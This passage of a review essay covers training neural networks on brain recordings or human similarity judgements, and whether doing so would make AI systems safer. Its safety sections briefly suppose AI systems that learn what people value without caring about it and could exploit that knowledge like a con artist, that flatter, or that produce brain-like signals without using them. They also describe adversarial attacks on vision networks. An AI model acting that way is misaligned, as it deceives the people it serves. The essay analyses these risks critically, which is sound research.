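| GRU | 1 | 58.4 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 50.8 |
| GRU | 2 | 60.7 | 26.8 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| GRU | 3 | 55.6 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 59.1 |
| Transformer | 1 | 24.3 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 39.4 |
| Transformer | 2 | 31.4 | 8.6 | 15.8 | 28.5 |
| Transformer | 3 | 28.2 | 15.9 | 16.8 | 30.1 |

Cortical training outperformed ordinary training in every row, often by half or more. Shuffled cortical activity did worse than no second target in three rows, so comparing against it overstates the benefit of the cortical data. Recorded movement is a much stronger baseline.

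Kapitonova and Ball also tested the controllers on eight reaches that they had withheld from the controller but used to build the targets, and on eight new directions, some only one degree from an old one. Across all 18 combinations of controller, monkey and set of reaches, the cortical target had the lowest error in 10 and the recorded movement target had the lowest in the other 8.

Cortical training's lead depends on one animal, monkey 2. It came out ahead in all six comparisons for that monkey, but in only four of the twelve for the other animals. For monkey 1, recorded movement came out ahead in five of six. The GRUs' performance with noisy feedback shows the same pattern, since cortical training was significantly better than recorded movement only for monkey 2.

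A further analysis supports cortical training more strongly. Kapitonova and Ball used half of the random starting points to choose the strengths and the other half to measure the errors, then averaged over monkeys and controllers. Errors with cortical training were 27% lower than with recorded movement on the trained reaches and 17% lower on the new directions. Both differences were significant, but a 15% difference on the withheld reaches was not. These tests treat the three monkeys as fixed, so they show that the result would probably hold for new starting points, but not that it would hold for a fourth monkey.

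They also looked for a property that the controllers might have acquired from the cortex. In motor cortex, similar patterns of activity tend to be followed by similar changes, a property called low tangling. If two nearly identical patterns led to very different next steps, a little noise could send the arm the wrong way. For a pattern *x*ᵢ that is changing at a rate *ẋ*ᵢ, tangling is

*Q*ᵢ = max over *j* of ‖*ẋ*ᵢ − *ẋ*ⱼ‖² / (‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² + 0.1*s*²)

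where *s*² is the total variance of the activity. Cortical training reduced tangling in the GRUs by 48% to 68%, although the loss did not reward this directly. Every other target reduced it too, and for monkey 3 recorded movement reduced it more than the cortex did. Low tangling went with low error across the monkeys and targets (a correlation of 0.69), so it may help to explain why the training works, but it is not a distinctive mark of the brain data.

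### Premotor cortex and a robot's vocabulary of movements

Some robots learn from video in which the actions are not labeled. A program called a tokenizer compares two frames and describes the change with a few codes from a fixed vocabulary, and a second program learns to predict the codes and turn them into movements. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (Jadhav, 2026) studied the 128-code tokenizer of Moto, an open-source system. Training rewards the tokenizer for reconstructing the second frame accurately but does not determine which movements share a code. Two runs from different random starting points grouped the same video clips in almost unrelated ways, with an agreement of 0.001 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. A second training target therefore has plenty of room to influence the grouping.

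Jadhav took the target from recordings of one macaque's ventral premotor cortex, an area involved in planning hand actions, while the monkey drew shapes. The tokenizer kept training on robot video but also received images of the monkey's pen strokes. A loss based on CKA trained it to use similar codes for shapes that evoked similar premotor activity. Jadhav trained on 13 kinds of shape and withheld five: a circle and an L-shaped stroke in four orientations. The scores below are Spearman correlations between the tokenizer's RDM and the premotor RDM for the five withheld shapes, averaged over four recording sessions.

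| Training target or comparison | Match with premotor cortex |
|---|---|
| Premotor cortex | 0.52 |
| Shuffled premotor cortex | 0.41 |
| None (two runs) | 0.24 and 0.26 |
| Random matrix with similar statistics | −0.03 |
| Descriptions of the shapes in words | −0.06 |
| Movement of the pen over the whole stroke | −0.17 |
| Initial direction of the pen (no training) | 0.65 |

The premotor target generalised to new shapes better than the other targets, but the shuffled control came fairly close. The gap of 0.11 is about 1.2 times its standard error across sessions. Each target had only one training run, and five shapes give only ten distances per session. The control is also flawed because Jadhav shuffled the labels of all the shapes before removing the withheld ones, so activity for three to five of the withheld shapes ended up in its training data. The control's score could reflect this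 leak, the general statistics of premotor activity or chance.

The initial direction of the pen is a bigger problem for the brain-based explanation. Jadhav calculated it from the first quarter of each stroke, and it matched premotor cortex better than any tokenizer did. This is probably because the recordings stop 0.2 seconds after a stroke begins, while a typical stroke lasts 0.8 to 1.0 seconds. The movement target was averaged over the whole stroke, so it was a weak test of the movement explanation. A tokenizer trained on initial direction might do as well as the premotor one, but Jadhav did not train one and does not claim to have found structure beyond movement.

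These scores also measure resemblance to the brain, which is what the training rewarded. The premotor tokenizer reconstructed video frames with 1.76 times the error of the tokenizers without a second target, and used only 44 of its 128 codes on the robot video. We don't yet know whether it helps a robot. Jadhav specified in advance that the premotor version must outperform both versions without a second target at simulated tasks. To support a specifically neural advantage, it must then outperform the version trained on whole-stroke movement. Even if it does, initial direction could still explain the advantage.

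### People's judgements as a cheaper teacher

For vision, the behavioural alternative to brain recordings is to ask people which things look alike. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) favoured this approach on the grounds that psychologists could infer human representations from behaviour but not yet from neural activity.

A common method is the odd-one-out choice, which Avitan and Golan also used. If someone picks the spoon from a cat, a dog and a spoon, the cat and the dog are the most similar pair for that person. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applied the same test to networks, counting the two pictures that produced the most similar activity as the most similar pair. Larger networks classified ImageNet photographs more accurately but did not consistently match people's choices better.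 People's judgements may therefore contain information that networks do not gain from greater capacity and ordinary labels.

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used such judgements as training data. They had 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 pictures of objects. They left the network itself alone and learned a linear transformation of its activity, replacing each pattern **x** with **Wx** + **b**. The transformation was meant to make the most similar pair in the network agree with the pair that people chose. For pictures *a*, *b* and *c* with similarities *S*, the model's probability that *a* and *b* are the pair is

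exp(*S*_ab) / [exp(*S*_ab) + exp(*S*_ac) + exp(*S*_bc)]

If the similarities are 3 for cat and dog, 1 for cat and spoon, and 0 for dog and spoon, the probability of choosing the spoon as the odd one out is 84%.

Maximising agreement with people made the network less useful for other tasks. The three pictures in each trial were chosen at random, so people's choices mostly reflected broad differences, such as animals against tools, and gave little information about which breeds of dog look alike. The transformation lost fine distinctions in getting the broad ones right. Among 50,000 ImageNet photographs, only 12.2% still had their original nearest neighbour after the transformation.

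Muttenthaler and colleagues solved this by adding two penalties, one for changing which photographs are close together in the original network and one for transforming the activity more than necessary. The new version preserved the nearest neighbour of 76.3% of the photographs and agreed with people only slightly less than the old one. It also improved performance on various tasks that involve learning a category from a few examples or noticing a picture that doesn't belong with the others.

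Human judgements are easier to collect than neural recordings because people can make them online, without surgery or a scanner. Learning a linear transformation is also far easier than retraining a network. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) takes the approach further.

The similarity judgements need controls too. Odd-one-out choices mainly convey broad categories, and several of the tasks on which the judgements helped involve categories of this kind, such as the 20 groups in CIFAR-100. A dictionary that groups words by meaning might supply the same information without anyone collecting judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues also cite evidence that text sometimes predicts people's similarity judgements better than image networks do.

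These results also don't show that judgements can replace IT recordings. They concern learning from a few examples, whereas the recording studies mainly tested whether networks resisted distortion or made human-like errors. A fair comparison would train one copy of a network on IT responses and another on similarity judgements for the same pictures, then run all of these tests on both. Training on recordings could still work better if the recordings contain distinctions that affect what people recognise but that people don't use, or can't report, when picking the odd one out.

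## Whether human-like representations would make AI systems safer

Some researchers hope that brain recordings can make AI systems safer as well as more capable. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument at length, mainly for future systems that act on their own. Its co-authors include Andreas Tolias, who helped lead the work on mice and monkeys. People cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without causing disasters and cooperate with one another. If these abilities depend on how the brain represents the world, an AI system with similar representations might share them.

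### The case for training on recordings

Labels record the answer a person gave but not how they reached it, so a network trained on them may rely on a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, and mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. Brain activity also reflects the steps between the picture and the answer, so a network trained to match it may have fewer shortcuts available. Mineault and colleagues compare this to process supervision, in which developers train a language model on the steps of a solution as well as the result.

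A neural recording might also provide more information per example than a label. Choosing one of 1,000 categories conveys at most about 10 bits, while a recording can contain thousands of numbers, though many are redundant or noisy.

Mineault and colleagues expect neural recordings to help most where labels are hard to get. People struggle to label complex emotions or explain how they avoided a car accident. Their behaviour also may not show whether they mean harm or are only flattering the listener.

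Proponents hope that human-like representations would make AI systems more robust to distorted or hostile inputs. They also hope that a system that groups situations as people do would extend an instruction to new cases in the way the person who gave it intended.

### The proponents' own doubts

Mineault and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration that brain data had improved a model in a way directly relevant to safety. They accepted that training on neural data had made some vision networks more robust, but objected that most of these studies compared those networks with ordinary ones rather than with networks trained to resist attacks.

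Their own simulations compared matching a teacher's representational geometry with adversarial training. The teacher was an adversarially trained network used in place of a brain. Student networks learned to classify simple artificial signals, and some also had to match the teacher's geometry on undistorted signals. With the smallest training set, students trained only on labels were right 45% of the time under attack. Matching the teacher's geometry raised this to 62%, and adversarial training raised it to 68%. Combining the two improved accuracy over adversarial training alone by at most about one percentage point.

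In a similar simulation with CIFAR-10 photographs, the benefit of matching the teacher's activity shrank as the researchers added noise to it, and eventually disappeared. Real recordings are noisy, so this is a serious problem unless a predictive model can clean them up. Mineault and colleagues conclude that there is only limited scope for using neural data directly to make networks more robust. They are more hopeful that understanding the brain will inspire new training methods.

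#### How much data it would take

To estimate how much recording a good predictive model of visual neurons would need, they combined ten earlier studies and fitted the curve

share of explainable variance = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* log *t* + *c*))

where *t* is recording time and *a* and *c* are fitted numbers. For macaques, reaching 80% would take about 3 hours of recording in V1 and 26 in V4. For mouse V1 it would take about 8. These are extrapolations, mostly for natural photographs similar to those used in training. A model could reach 80% on such photographs and still predict responses to unusual pictures badly.

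Improving a large language model would probably take much more recording. Mineault and colleagues suggest recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds, but they first want evidence that recordings offer something behaviour doesn't, or more information for the same money.

Their benchmark for the second condition is an estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. They compare it with the rates at which computers have decoded brain activity. Electrodes have reached about 13 bits per second for speech, fMRI about 7 for text, and EEG about 1.3 for free spelling. Because fMRI is expensive to run, they see more potential in electrodes and in functional ultrasound, a newer method whose best reported rate is still below 0.1.

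Decoding rates are a poor guide to whether neural recordings are worth collecting, because they mostly measure how fast a computer can recover something the person could have said, typed or pointed to. The case for collecting brain data depends on it containing information that people can't easily express, and a high decoding rate for speech doesn't show that it does.

### A test on moral reasoning

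In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on moral judgment. They used existing fMRI recordings of people who read short descriptions of moral, immoral and neutral actions and then rated each action from 1 to 4. They chose a version of the data that summarised each brain image as activity in 1,024 regions.

The researchers tuned four text models with 108 million to 864 million weights: two sizes of BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. A linear readout predicted the fMRI data from the model's summary of each description. Another readout answered questions about everyday morality from a test called ETHICS. They tuned some copies on ETHICS alone and others on both ETHICS and fMRI, in 450 training runs altogether. The table gives average accuracy on the two ETHICS test sets.

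| Model | Standard set, ETHICS only | Standard set, with fMRI | Hard set, ETHICS only | Hard set, with fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% | 52.3% | 47.3% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 59.5% | 51.8% |

The recordings produced no consistent improvement. Two models did slightly better with them and two did worse, but most of these differences were far smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. For RoBERTa tuned on ETHICS alone, the reported range on the standard set is from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 92%. The large drop for DeBERTa is also unreliable, because it comes from comparing nine runs with only three.

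Tuning didn't make the models more brain-like either. When Karpov and colleagues tuned the models on both kinds of data, average linear predictivity went from 0.217 to 0.213 for BERT-large, from 0.173 to 0.156 for RoBERTa and from 0.271 to 0.273 for DeBERTa. The models also predicted activity in regions associated with moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which the researchers included as a control.

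The experiment never produced a more brain-like model, so it didn't test whether such a model would make better moral judgments. It shows only that this procedure failed to transfer useful information from these recordings. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data. That is plausible, although Schwartz and colleagues improved BERT's predictions of brain activity using recordings from a single 43-minute reading session.

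### Whether human-like vision networks are more secure

Another approach is to check whether existing networks that are more human-like are also harder to attack. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel did this for 144 vision networks, using the networks' scores on 105 Brain-Score tests. These included neural and behavioural tests as well as engineering tasks, such as recognising distorted pictures.

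The researchers attacked every network with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four methods for finding adversarial perturbations. They allowed each pixel to change by at most a quarter, a half or one full brightness level in an ordinary image file. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy under attack each average score accounted for.

| Average score | Quarter of a level | Half a level | One level |
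|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering tasks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

All three relations were weak, and none was significant for the largest perturbations, which were still very small.

Some individual tests predicted robustness better than the averages did. Under the strongest attack, the most predictive neural test measured similarity to V2 responses to textures, and the most predictive engineering tests measured whether a network classifies objects by shape rather than texture. The fMRI tests tended to have the most negative relation with robustness, which is discouraging for the hope that human recordings could make networks more secure.

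The 105 tests and three attack strengths give 315 correlations, of which about 16 would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if no test were related to robustness. The best individual results therefore need confirmation on other networks. The general pattern also changed with the sample. In an earlier version of *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, with 118 networks, the neural tests had the more stable and positive relation with robustness as attacks grew stronger, while the engineering tests had a mix of positive and negative correlations. In the later version, with 144 networks, this pattern was reversed. The link with shape and texture appeared in both versions.

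#### Why a correlation across networks is not enough

Hoak and colleagues suggest that raising a network's scores on the tests that best predict robustness could make it more robust. The correlations between scores and robustness don't establish this, because something else could have produced both. For example, their sample included adversarially trained networks, and adversarial training makes networks more robust but may also make them rely more on shape.

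Suppose 100 ordinary networks score around 0.3 on a test of human-likeness and correctly classify 10% of adversarially altered pictures, while 20 adversarially trained networks score around 0.5 and correctly classify 50%. Human-likeness and robustness will be strongly correlated across all 120 networks. Yet if the two are unrelated within each group, raising an ordinary network's score to 0.5 might not make it more robust. A shared training method would also explain why the most robust networks in the study had similar profiles across the tests.

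A weak correlation doesn't prove that neural training is useless, either, because other differences between the networks, such as architecture and training data, could hide a real effect.

The study does weaken a 2020 result that linked a V1-like front end to robustness. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven networks with a simulated V1 at the front because these networks interfere with the calculations that AutoAttack relies on, which can make a network look more robust than it is. They suspect that this happened in the 2020 study.

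### Learning from a few examples

The hope that AI systems will generalise as people do has some theoretical support. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a teacher who describes an unfamiliar object by answering questions such as "is it more like a cat or a hammer?" The learner interprets each answer using its own sense of what is similar. If the learner and teacher disagree on a fraction ε of such comparisons, each answer conveys at most

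*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits. When they disagree on 10% of comparisons, *C* is 0.53, so the learner needs about 1.9 times as many answers as one that always agrees. At 30% it needs about 8.4 times as many, and at 50% the answers are useless. Beyond that point the answers become informative again, because a learner that is usually wrong can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst learning at intermediate agreement.

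Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks with people, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 participants. The networks then learned the categories in CIFAR-100 from 1 to 80 examples each. Those that agreed most and least with people learned better than those in the middle, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ImageNet accuracy. The most human-like networks also performed better on sketches, paintings and natural photographs that fool most networks.

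The results fit the theory less closely than they seem to, because the theory predicts a low point at 50% disagreement, while the experiment compared the extremes with networks near the sample's average, which may not be at 50%. The result is also another correlation across existing networks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary, since some networks very unlike humans also learned well. They measured human-likeness with people's judgments, so their findings support using those judgments, a cheaper alternative to brain recordings, at least as much as using the recordings.

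### Learning what people value

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, apply similar reasoning to morality. They imagine a household robot that receives a penalty for stealing sweets. It should conclude, without first stealing a wallet, that it must not do that either.

In the simplest version of their model, the robot has learned about one action, with score *y*, and predicts the score of a new action as

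*ŷ* = *ky*

where *k* is how similar the robot takes the two actions to be, from 0 to 1. Suppose stealing sweets scored −2. A robot that gives the two thefts a similarity of 0.9 predicts −1.8 for stealing the wallet and avoids it. If the similarity is only 0.1, the prediction is −0.2, and the robot may well take the wallet.

Wynn and colleagues tested this idea with written descriptions of actions that people had scored. In the basic procedure, a simulated agent chose among 10 of 50 actions at each of 1,000 steps and received a noisy version of the human score for its choice. The agent's measure of how similar the actions were to each other stayed fixed while it learned. Agents with more human-like similarity measures chose fewer harmful actions, learned faster and did better on actions they had not seen before. This held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

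Part of this advantage may come from the similarity judgments themselves. People may judge two actions similar because both are wrong, so the similarity table may already contain some of the moral scores the agent has to learn. Comparing the agents with one whose similarities reflect only the actions' non-moral features would help measure this effect.

The agent's goal comes from the scores, not from its representations. Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient. An agent rewarded for causing harm could use the same similarities to find harmful actions faster. A single score may also be too simple. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a hierarchical structure, and that reducing them to one number loses much of it.

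### From representing values to acting on them

The main weakness in the argument for safety is that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A con artist needs to know what a victim values in order to exploit them. Brain-tuning could make an AI system better at predicting moral disapproval without making it less likely to act in ways people disapprove of, because the training rewards a model for containing information that predicts brain activity, whether or not the model uses that information to select its actions.

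Mineault and colleagues' best reply is to train models on the process of deciding as well as on perception. They suggest, for example, that a language model could learn to generate a hidden sequence representing a person's brain activity during a difficult task, then base its answer on that sequence. This would connect the brain-like representation to the model's behaviour more directly than a discarded readout does. Researchers would still have to check that changing the hidden sequence changes the answer, since a model can learn to produce the sequence without using it.

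#### Human faults

People also make mistakes, favour their own group and deceive one another, so a faithful copy of human representations could include the basis for these behaviours. Mineault and colleagues accept this objection and propose copying the robustness of human perception and the capacity to cooperate, but not aggression or the desire for power. They also discuss inferring the brain's reward functions so that developers could inspect them and decide which ones to use. They think an AI system might need different values from ours anyway, because it would have a different role.

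Selective copying makes sense for vision, where researchers can choose tasks that people do well and check the results against known answers. It is much harder for moral judgment, because a recording of someone judging a stranger doesn't separate fairness from prejudice. A network trained to match the recording will learn from both. To remove the prejudice, developers need an independent standard of good judgment, and they could use that standard to train the network directly.

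A more modest defence is that human-like systems need only be safer than the alternatives. Mineault and colleagues discuss this argument for whole-brain simulations, where it would rest on people's long experience of predicting and managing other people. It applies less well to a language model with a few brain-like layers, which might seem familiar but behave in unfamiliar ways.

#### From pictures and stories to choices

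Most of the recordings used to train networks come from people or animals looking at pictures, listening to stories or reading. A network that represents pictures of knives with a geometry similar to the brain's doesn't necessarily make similar decisions about when to use a knife. Even within vision, the gains in the monkey IT study did not extend to kinds of object missing from the recordings. Nobody can record a person in some of the situations that most worry safety researchers, such as controlling thousands of copies of oneself.

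Mineault and colleagues propose recording people's brain activity for more than 10 hours each while they play complex games involving cooperation, bargaining and ethical choices, such as Diplomacy or text adventures designed to test moral behaviour. Scientists have compared brain activity during simpler games with the activity of game-playing networks, but Mineault and colleagues knew of no attempt to train a network on such recordings.

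Games would at least connect the recordings to decisions. They would also supply a strong rival training signal, because the players' moves can be recorded in every game with little extra effort. To show that the brain data matter, researchers would have to train one copy of an agent on the moves and another on both the moves and the recordings, then compare their behavior in games that neither was trained on.
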